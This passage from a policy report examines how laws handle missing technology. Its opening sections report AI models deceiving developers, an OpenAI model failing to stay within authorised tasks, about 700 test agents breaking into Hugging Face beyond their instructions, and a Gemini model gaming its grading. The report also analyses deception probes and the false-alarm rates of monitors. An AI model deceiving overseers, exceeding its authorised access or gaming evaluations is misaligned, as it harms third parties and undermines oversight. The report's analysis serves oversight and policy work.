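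Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested such probes on Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary, honest chat responses would trigger an alarm. The probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in their test scenarios. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

The scenarios were artificial, which is one reason for caution. Researchers knew which answers were deceptive because they had set up the situations. Nobody has a large, reliably labelled collection of examples of models deceiving their developers in ordinary work. A probe may have learned to recognise something that accompanies staged deception, such as role-play, rather than deception itself. Probes also need access to the model's activations, so outside evaluators can use them only if the developer cooperates.

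### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Rare deception creates the same problem as rare misuse of a hosted model: most alarms are false. Let b be the share of actions that are deceptive, s the share of deceptive actions that a monitor catches, and f the share of honest actions that it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is right is:

sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions and 1 in 100,000 is deceptive. A monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 95 of the 100 deceptive actions. It also flags 99,999 honest actions, so only about 1 alarm in 1,050 is for a deceptive action. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take more than 8,300 hours, or nearly five years of one person's work.

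The company could instead investigate only the actions that several monitors flag. The next table assumes that all the monitors have the same error rates and that their errors are independent.

| Monitors that must all raise an alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 99,999 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| 2 | 90 | 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 3 | 86 | 10 | about 9 in 10 |

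With two monitors, the review takes about 91 hours, which a company could easily manage. Real monitors will do worse because their errors overlap, but a probe and a monitor that reads written reasoning should share fewer mistakes because they use different evidence.

A company could also use a single, stricter monitor. For half its alarms to be right at the same detection rate, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 105,000 honest actions. By the statistical rule of three, demonstrating that accuracy would take about 316,000 actions known to be honest, with no false alarms.

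The calculation treats each action separately, which can make detection look harder than it is. If a model deceives its developer ten times during one task and a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each deception, the monitor will miss all ten only about once in a thousand such tasks. Sustained deception is therefore easier to detect than a single false statement, unless the same weakness makes the monitor miss every instance.

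### A model that OpenAI did not release

Companies already act on what these methods find. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

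This is good evidence that tests can detect some deception before release and that a company will sometimes accept a commercial loss because of what they find. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Neither result shows how much deception the tests missed. If OpenAI found the deception only in tests designed to elicit it, SB 53 would not have required an incident report.

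### Whether a developer gains by looking less

Under the reporting clause, a company that monitors its model more carefully can appear to have the more dangerous model. Suppose two companies' models each commit ten reportable deceptions a year. One company monitors everything, discovers eight, and has to file eight reports and explain them to the state. The other barely monitors its model, discovers one, and files one report. Both have complied with the clause.

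Other parts of SB 53 reduce this incentive. Most importantly, large developers must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will circumvent oversight. A company that promises continuous monitoring and then switches it off is in breach, even if it never discovers an incident.

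Each company writes its own framework, so a vague promise creates a weak duty, while a precise one may depend on measurements that nobody can yet make. In February 2026 a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. OpenAI replied that the model had not shown the long-range autonomy that would have made them necessary (Fortune, 2026), but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and relied on proxies. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments for its latest models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). That allegation can be checked without new detection technology.

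Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal that a company has hardly looked for deception, but the law doesn't set a minimum standard for the assessments. A separate provision prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that has not looked can truthfully state that it knows of no incidents, but it might violate this provision if it presents that as evidence that its model is safe.

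Employees are a stronger check. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general. An engineer who knows that managers ignored thousands of alarms could report it. Members of the public can report incidents too, but they usually see only the effects. Together, these provisions make it risky to conceal a known deception, but they do much less about one that nobody looked for.

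Companies also have their own reasons to look for deception, because an agent that lies about its work is a poor product. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though no reporting duty forced it to. This incentive is strongest for deception that customers would notice, and may be weaker for rare behaviour that affects only the company's internal monitoring.

### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

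*‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models, about 700 AI agents compromised some of OpenAI's systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed better monitoring during internal testing.

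The state held that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". LawAI considered it far from clear whether the incident met the threshold.

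A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage does not fit the definition's three types of incident that require harm, so it could qualify only as deception. But an agent can break through a security barrier without deceiving anyone. Even if some of the agents' conduct did mislead OpenAI, the state would have to decide whether that conduct demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exclusion for evaluations may not have applied, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI was testing hacking.

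According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), the same incident was reportable in the EU, and OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. The article warns that future incidents may not be reportable. This one fit the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches well, because a break-in leaves evidence on somebody else's servers and nobody has to establish whether the model was trying to deceive its developer.

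METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, also examined what had happened. The investigators were two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Mission Local reports that OpenAI gave them access, but that they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately on what it knew and when. A regulator enforcing a law whose deadline starts at discovery would need to know what the company knew and when. Unless the law gives outside evaluators a right to more, they can check a developer's account of its model's behaviour only within the scope the developer accepts.

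California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other powers. In September he opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its security, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the company had knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public. Bonta also accused OpenAI of failing to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents. An attorney general can subpoena information that SB 53 does not require a company to report, but has to know that something happened before asking about it.

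### California's next steps

In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports one expert's suspicion that the cost of such rules would hold back smaller competitors. That may be true, but the proposal would address SB 53's main weakness by making developers responsible for failing to look for such incidents. It would also cover the period before release, when the July incident happened.

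The state went further in recommendations published on 18 November. Under them, California would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to report more types of incident and develop verified ways to contain and shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

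None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California has already enacted two related laws: SB 813, on independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors.

Independent testing would make it harder for a company to benefit from not looking for deception. It would also suit SB 53, which the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes as letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. The report calls for stronger outside assessment and fuller incident reporting. But the testers would rely on the same behavioural tests, written reasoning and probes as the developers, so no tester could honestly certify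 that a model never deceives its developer, even if the law required it. A legislature can still require testers to use every available method and give them access to the activations, the logs and the alarms that nobody reviewed.

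## Wording that limits a duty to what is feasible or waits for a capability

Legislators who know that a technology does not exist yet often use a feasibility qualifier, wording such as "as far as technically feasible" that limits a duty to what can be done. The company then has some duty from the first day, and that duty grows as technology improves. Legislators can also use a capability-triggered clause, which starts, stops or changes a duty when a stated technical ability exists. Under such a clause, a company may have no duty until an official decides that the technology exists.

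### Four qualifiers that sound alike

Whether something is "technically feasible" depends on what existing methods can do, and sometimes on cost. Article 50(2) of the AI Act lists cost among the factors to consider, so a provider can argue that a very expensive watermark is not feasible. American law limits workers' exposure to toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the US Supreme Court held that this means capable of being done. The regulator did not have to show that the health benefits justified the expense, but it did have to consider whether the industry could survive the expense.

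"State of the art" depends on what good practitioners do. In a 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished three standards. The generally recognised rules of technology are what most practitioners already follow. The state of the art also includes advanced methods that are not yet common. Under the strictest standard, the state of science and technology, the licensing authority must refuse a licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet provide it. The AI Act's "generally acknowledged state of the art" seems to lie between the first two, so a provider does not have to wait for new research before selling its system.

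"Reasonable" brings in cost directly. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if:

B < P × L

The Hand formula, a US test for negligence, requires a precaution when B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. British workplace law is stricter. An employer must do what is "reasonably practicable", and courts have held since 1949 that it may omit a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

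Article 10(3) of the AI Act uses the phrase "to the best extent possible" in its wording on data quality. The phrase doesn't mention cost, and it sounds more demanding than "reasonable" because a measure can be possible even if it is expensive. But EU law has a general principle of proportionality, so a provider could probably object to an extreme cost.

Who bears the burden of proof depends more on the surrounding law than on the qualifier. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove that the defendant took too little care. When British authorities prosecute an employer under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request, so a provider would have to explain why it could not do more.

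### One duty in five versions

A fictional law requires providers of voice-cloning apps to prevent their systems from copying a voice without the speaker's consent. One provider faces 10,000 such attempts a year. Like most of its respected competitors, it uses Tool A, which costs €200,000 a year and stops 90% of the attempts. Tool B can be bought for €3 million a year and stops 97%, but few companies use it. Researchers have a prototype that stops 99% in the laboratory, and nobody knows how to stop every attempt.

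| Wording added to the duty | What the provider has to match | Does cost count? | Result for a provider using Tool A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Perfect prevention | No | Breach |
| "As far as technically feasible" | Tool B, since it works and is on sale | Only if the law provides for it | Breach, unless cost counts |
| "To the best extent possible" | Tool B, perhaps with extra checks by staff | Probably only if extreme | Probably a breach |
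| "In line with the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Tool A, if experts recognise it as good practice | Indirectly, because price affects what becomes common | Compliance |
| "By reasonable measures" | Whichever tool is worth its cost | Yes | Depends on the harm |

In the last row, Tool B would stop another 700 attempts for an extra €2.8 million, or €4,000 per attempt. Under Hand's formula, the provider should buy it if an unauthorised clone does more than €4,000 of harm on average. The average harm may be unknown, in which case whoever bears the burden of proof is likely to lose.

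The result can also change without any amendment to the law. If competitors adopt Tool B, it will become the state of the art, and a provider that still uses Tool A will no longer meet that standard. If the price of Tool B falls to €1 million, the break-even point under the "reasonable" version will drop to about €1,140 of harm per clone.

### How a qualifier can empty a duty

If Tools A and B did not exist, a provider could comply with the "technically feasible" version by doing nothing. The people whose voices it copied would have a legal right but no actual protection. The companies that owe the duty also do much of the research that determines what is feasible. If they all kept using Tool A, the state of the art would remain at 90%, and each could cite the others' use of it as evidence of good practice.

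Courts have sometimes refused to let an industry set its own standard. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two American tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt available devices. That reasoning would support a claim against a provider that ignored Tool B, but not against one that lacked a tool nobody had built.

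A legislature can limit this problem by qualifying only part of a duty. Article 50(2) requires marks and applies the feasibility qualifier only to how well they must work. Article 10(3) sets a weaker minimum because its qualifier covers both the errors and the gaps in a data set. A qualifier can also be temporary, as with the transparency Code's limits on access to text detectors.

### Triggers that respond to danger

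Some duties take effect only once there is a means of compliance, such as software that can find illegal images without exposing private messages. Others take effect once a model has a dangerous ability. For instance, a company might have to add safeguards once its model can help somebody make a biological weapon. For this second kind of duty, the missing technology may be a reliable test of what the model can do.

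The AI Act avoids that test by using its threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Developers can estimate a model's total in advance with a common approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. The version with 70 billion weights was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold.

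The number of operations used to train a model is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model two years later with an eighth of the computing power and stay under the threshold. A developer can also make a model under the threshold more capable by training it on a stronger model's answers or letting it reason for longer before it replies.

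The Act therefore presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate smaller models or change the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using such thresholds in a similar way in 2024, as a first filter to decide which models need closer study. A first filter can include a few harmless models without doing much damage.

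Companies have tried to tie the trigger to a model's abilities. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to put stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea under that name in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. Anthropic had adopted such a policy in 2023.

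In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under this policy because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that it had. That is a sensible response to a weak test, because uncertainty leads to more protection. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also had no definitive test, in this case for long-range autonomy, but it treated the corresponding safeguards as unnecessary. Each developer decided for itself whether its model had met the condition for stronger safeguards.

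Laws based on what a model can do are still uncommon outside the United States and China. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of 19 countries and the EU. They found that prohibitions applied to what people do with a system nearly four times as often as to what the system can do, so enforcement tends to come only after harm has occurred.

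### Encrypted messages in the United Kingdom

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's device can read it, so the company carrying the message can't check it for images of child abuse. The main alternative is client-side scanning, in which software examines the content on the user's device before encryption. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it in 2022 after criticism.

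Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which took effect on 10 January 2024, lets the British regulator Ofcom order a service to find child abuse material, even in private messages. While the bill was before Parliament, messaging companies objected that nobody could do this without breaking encryption. On 6 September 2023 the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could order such a search only where it was technically feasible, according to Computer Weekly's *UK minister fails to reassure tech companies over encryption risk*.

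Lord Moylan, a member of the minister's own party, pointed out in the same debate that the clause contained no such limit. Parkinson replied that Ofcom could not require technology if none met the bill's standards of accuracy and privacy (Hansard, *Online Safety Bill*, 2023).

As Moylan said, the official text, *Notices to deal with terrorism content or CSEA content (or both)*, does not mention technical feasibility. It requires a notice to be "necessary and proportionate". Ofcom can order a service either to use "accredited technology" or to use its "best endeavours to develop or source technology" that finds child abuse material and meets the government's accuracy standards.

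Only the first option depends on a tool already existing. Under the second, if no technical solution exists for a particular service's design, Ofcom can direct the company to use its best endeavours to develop or find one. A minister confirmed this in a written answer of November 2025, which Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025) reproduces. The duty is one of effort, but Moylan had already asked what would happen if a company said it had done its best and Ofcom did not believe it.

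Ofcom has since supplied part of the missing limit. The Act makes technical feasibility a principle for Ofcom's codes of practice but does not require Ofcom to consider it for notices. Ofcom commits to doing so in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). It will also consider cost, as A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* explains. These assurances are in guidance, which Ofcom can revise without a new Act.

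A tool can be accredited if it meets minimum standards of accuracy. At that stage, Ofcom does not assess how the tool would perform, or what risks it would create, in an encrypted service. It intends to consider those risks before issuing a particular notice. A tool could therefore be accredited for recognising illegal images accurately even if nobody has shown that an encrypted service could use it safely. The standards also do not require independent tests of a tool's accuracy on a common set of images.

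The process has been slow. Ofcom (2026) reported in February that this part of the regime was not yet active. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Ofcom had announced no accredited tool by 16 November, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). The consultancy PUBLIC estimated in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025) that setting up a scheme would take 6 to 14 months and accrediting a tool another 4 to 9. If the set-up began when the standards were published, the first tool would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028. Ofcom would then need an expert report and a warning notice before it could order anyone to use the tool.

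Ofcom's revised guidance for encrypted chats lets platforms judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms. This gives children some protection without platforms reading messages, though Ofcom acknowledges that it may interfere significantly with privacy. The same rules, which still need Parliament's approval, do not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but high cost alone is not a defence.

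A long delay suits opponents of scanning. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that notices would in effect end access to end-to-end encrypted messaging in the United Kingdom and would breach human rights law. If that is right, no improvement in accuracy will make such a notice acceptable. The dispute is then about whether to allow scanning at all, and Parliament left that decision to a regulator by framing it as a technical question.

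### New Jersey's smart guns

A smart gun is designed to fire only for its authorised user, whom it recognises by a fingerprint or a radio signal, for example. New Jersey wanted such guns to prevent accidents with children, but no company sold one in 2002. In December that year, the state enacted a law that would restrict dealers to smart guns only after they came on the market. The attorney general had to report every six months on whether they were available. Three years after a manufacturer first delivered a production model to a dealer anywhere in the United States, dealers in New Jersey would be allowed to sell almost no other kind of handgun.

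In theory, this offered an inventor a large reward, because every handgun buyer in the state would need the new product. It also gave opponents of the mandate a reason to keep the product out of shops, including those in other states.

The German company Armatix tried to enter the American market in 2014 with the iP1, a pistol that worked only near a matching wristwatch. A shop in California displayed it, then denied any connection with it after protests. A dealer in Maryland said he would sell it, received death threats, and gave up almost immediately. The law's sponsor, Loretta Weinberg, offered to seek its repeal if the National Rifle Association, the main gun owners' lobby, promised not to obstruct smart guns.

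In November 2014 New Jersey's acting attorney general decided that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition because it did not restrict use to an authorised person. Anyone could fire the pistol while it was within about ten inches of the watch. The countdown never began, and in 2019 the state replaced the mandate with a much milder rule that requires dealers to stock at least one smart gun once a state commission has approved a model.

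The strongest objection to triggers is that they can discourage the invention that would activate them, and New Jersey's experience is the best evidence for it. Still, the law was not the only obstacle to smart guns. Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000, two years before the law, after the company agreed with the federal government to develop smart guns, among other concessions. Many buyers also doubted that the electronics would work in an emergency. Repeal did not quickly lead to a product either. The American company Biofire began taking orders for its smart gun only in 2023.

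### Microstamping in California

Microstamping engraves tiny characters on internal parts of a pistol, such as the tip of the firing pin. Each shot stamps the gun's make, model and serial number onto the cartridge case, which police may find at the scene of a crime. In October 2007 California enacted a law requiring microstamping in new models of semiautomatic pistol from 2010, with the characters in at least two places inside the gun. Models already on the state's roster of approved handguns could stay on sale without it.

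The law could take effect only after the state's Department of Justice certified that the technology was available to more than one manufacturer "unencumbered by any patent restrictions". Legislators wanted to prevent a patent holder from controlling the market, but the condition also gave opponents a cheap way to delay the law. The Calguns Foundation, a gun-rights group, paid a $555 fee to keep one of the patents from lapsing.

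The department issued the certificate in May 2013. It established that manufacturers were legally free to use the technology, but not that they could build a reliable pistol with it. Manufacturers maintained that a firing pin could mark a cartridge, but that no one could make the second mark the law required. None of them submitted a microstamping pistol for approval. They avoided the requirement by continuing to sell their older models and offering Californians no new ones.

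Two industry associations sued in 2014 to block the requirement, citing a maxim in California's Civil Code, "The law never requires impossibilities". The California Supreme Court ruled against them in June 2018. It held that courts can use the maxim to interpret a statute, and may sometimes excuse a person who cannot comply if the legislature intended that, but cannot use the maxim to strike down the statute. The case had not reached trial, so the court did not decide whether microstamping in two places was impossible.

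Under the ruling, a California court will not cancel a company's duty solely because it is impossible to meet. The company would need another argument, such as one based on a constitutional right, or would have to persuade the legislature to change the law.

California's legislature responded in 2020 by reducing the requirement to a mark from one place, effective July 2022. It also ordered the department to remove three older pistols from the roster for every new one added. The removal rule was meant to stop manufacturers from relying on old models indefinitely, but it may have made the first compliant pistol even less welcome, because adding it would take three others off the market.

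In March 2023 a federal judge suspended the microstamping requirement for new models on constitutional grounds, noting that no new semiautomatic pistol had joined the roster since 2013. That September the state enacted a different scheme which, unlike the old one, required the department to determine whether microstamping was technologically viable, with a deadline of March 2025. From 1 January 2028, the scheme bars dealers from selling semiautomatic pistols without microstamping.

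### What a workable trigger must settle

All three original laws named an official to decide when the technology was ready. They differed in what that official had to check, and none set a final date.

| | UK, section 121 | New Jersey, 2002 | California, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | Ofcom or a body it appoints | Attorney general | Department of Justice |
| By what test | Accuracy, but not safe use in encrypted services | One qualifying model delivered to any dealer in the country | Freedom from patent restrictions |
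| What applies meanwhile | Other child safety rules | No restriction to smart guns | Approval without microstamping |
| Who gains from delay | Encrypted services and users who value privacy | People who oppose the mandate | Manufacturers and gun-rights groups |
| Final date | None | None | None |

Similar choices would arise if a legislature required AI companies to remove a person's data from a model's weights once a reliable method of unlearning existed. A company that would have to use the method should not be the one to certify that it is reliable. A single demonstration on a small model would be too weak a test, since New Jersey's law shows how much can depend on one product. A better test would use a model as large as those in use and let independent researchers try to recover the data. It would also check the cost, because a method as expensive as retraining would change little.

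Until then, the law could require companies to filter outputs and remove the data from future training sets. Without an interim duty, a company would not have to do anything until the trigger was met, and it would have a strong reason to hope that never happened.

Incentives are harder to fix, because AI companies employ many of the researchers who would develop the method. A company that succeeded would trigger an expensive duty for itself and its competitors, so it could keep the result secret or fund other work instead. A legislature could pay for research at universities, or reward the first company to comply, for example with a period of lighter inspection. A long delay between certification and the start of the duty would also reduce the burden on a company that succeeded, but people would wait longer for erasure.

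A final date prevents indefinite delay, which is why the Commission included one in its proposal to tie the AI Act's high-risk duties to the arrival of standards. But if the duty takes effect on that date and the technology still doesn't exist, the law requires something nobody can do, which is the problem the trigger was meant to avoid. It is safer to require the legislature to decide at that point, if nobody has certified a method, whether to extend the interim duty, restrict the product or give up the requirement.

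## Leaving the technical content to standards not yet written

The AI Act leaves most of its technical content to standards, which is why the Commission wanted to tie the high-risk duties to them. This is standards deferral, in which legislators write a duty in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and specialists later work out what it means in practice. A legislature can then pass a law before anyone agrees on how to measure compliance, but the duty may start to apply before the specialists have finished.

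### How a standard gets legal force

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by putting only "essential requirements" in the law. The Commission then asks recognised private organisations to write harmonised standards that spell out how to meet them. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. Experts from those countries draft a standard, anyone can comment on it during a public enquiry, and the members normally hold a formal vote. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, as it explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman.

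The listing creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A company may use another method, but it must then demonstrate compliance without the presumption. Standards matter even more for biometric systems such as facial recognition. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of these systems can generally assess their own compliance only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they need an outside assessor.

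That substitute is a common specification, meaning technical rules that the Commission writes itself. Article 41 allows this if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, and if no suitable standard is likely to be listed within a reasonable period. Following a common specification gives a provider the same presumption of conformity. A provider that departs from it must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

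The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications for AI. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

### More than three years for the first standard

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission sent its request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed it, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline last updated in October 2026.

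CEN and CENELEC had warned of the delay in September 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one that matched the Act's final text. The new request covers ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later, and the committee missed that one too.

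CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two organisations adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The organisations aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

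So far one standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. It describes a quality management system, the procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and monitors its products. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal.

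The others were still in development in late October. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists among them drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it may have to be extended a second time. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models.

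### Why the high-risk duties have fixed dates

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until it had confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available. Duties for uses such as hiring and credit would have applied six months after that confirmation, and duties for AI in regulated products twelve months after it. If no confirmation came, the duties would have applied from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

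The national governments and the European Parliament dropped the trigger and kept the two final dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan for. Under the proposal, a company that makes hiring tools might have had only six months' notice, and the Commission, which decides when to list a standard, would also have decided when the law began to apply. But with fixed dates, the duties will start even if the standards are not ready.

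The European Union's Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, therefore postponed the first group of duties by 16 months and the second by 12. Recital 2 says that late standards and late national authorities had caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Recital 40 adds that these delays, along with missing common specifications and guidance, "jeopardise the effective entry into application of those obligations". Both recitals attribute the problem to late or missing documents and authorities, and neither mentions that some of the required technical capabilities might not exist.

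Legislators did not consider standards essential for every duty. The same regulation banned systems that generate intimate images without consent, with about four months' notice and no standard.

The new dates leave little time. CEN and CENELEC were preparing to open the public enquiry on EN 18286 in late October 2025, and the standard took legal effect almost a year later. A draft moving at the same speed would have to enter its enquiry by about December 2026 to reach the Official Journal before the duties for hiring tools begin. Even then, companies would have almost no time to apply it. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, for *European AI Standards*. These organisations were already having to prepare for standards that existed only as drafts.

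### Unsolved science or slow committees

The Commission's 2025 request justifies the new deadline by calling the subject "technically complex and novel". That is a fair description of cybersecurity for AI. But the logging standard is also unfinished, and engineers have recorded what software does for decades. If missing science were the main cause of the delay, the logging standard should have arrived long ago. (It belongs to a three-part standard with transparency and human oversight, so the committee may be holding it back to keep the parts consistent.)

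Part of the delay comes from the timing of the requests. The committee worked for more than a year from a request based on a draft of the law. The final Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, nine months before the first deadline, but the request based on it came after that deadline.

The committee also had to write more than it might have expected. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023, but the Commission ruled that it could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The international standard focuses on risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A bank could manage risks to its objectives well while its credit-scoring tool treated applicants unfairly. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), from the European Trade Union Confederation,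 reports that JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies. This gave European experts more control over the content but also more of the work.

Agreement is slow in a large committee. Around 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The emergency measures also suggest that too few people could finish a text, since the small drafting group was made up of experts who were already active.

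The best evidence about the drafts comes from February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all of them. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The problems with fit, structure and scope are mostly matters of coordination and editing. The problem with technical detail might be scientific, because a committee may stay vague when nobody knows what figure to write down.

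Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, but procedure and late requests seem to explain most of the delay. Using a smaller drafting group and skipping one vote can save months, but neither can produce a test method that researchers have not invented. A committee can still finish a standard without such a method by telling each company to choose its own and document the choice. Unsolved scientific problems may therefore affect what a standard contains more than when it appears.

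### Processes and thresholds

A standard can either list steps that a company must take (a process standard) or set a result that a tester can measure (a threshold standard). The EU already has thresholds for some medical products, in common specifications that the Commission adopted in 2022. A screening test for HIV, for example, must detect the infection in every one of several hundred samples from infected people. It must also be tested on at least 5,000 blood donors and give a negative result for at least 99.5% of them. Laboratories can apply these thresholds because they can establish who is infected independently of the test.

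The next table shows how the two types could differ for the AI Act. The figures are invented.

| Duty | Possible process | Possible threshold | What the threshold depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Write a policy on keeping records | Record the time and model version of every decision | Existing software |
| Accuracy | Choose a measure, test the system and declare the result | At least 95% correct on a shared test set | Cases with known right answers |
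| Human oversight | Train reviewers and record their overrides | Reviewers catch 80% of planted errors | Realistic planted errors |
| Cybersecurity | Test against a list of known attacks | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed | An agreed way to simulate attackers who adapt |

EN 18286 is a process standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it sets requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. An inspector can check whether a company has a testing procedure and follows it, but the standard does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be.

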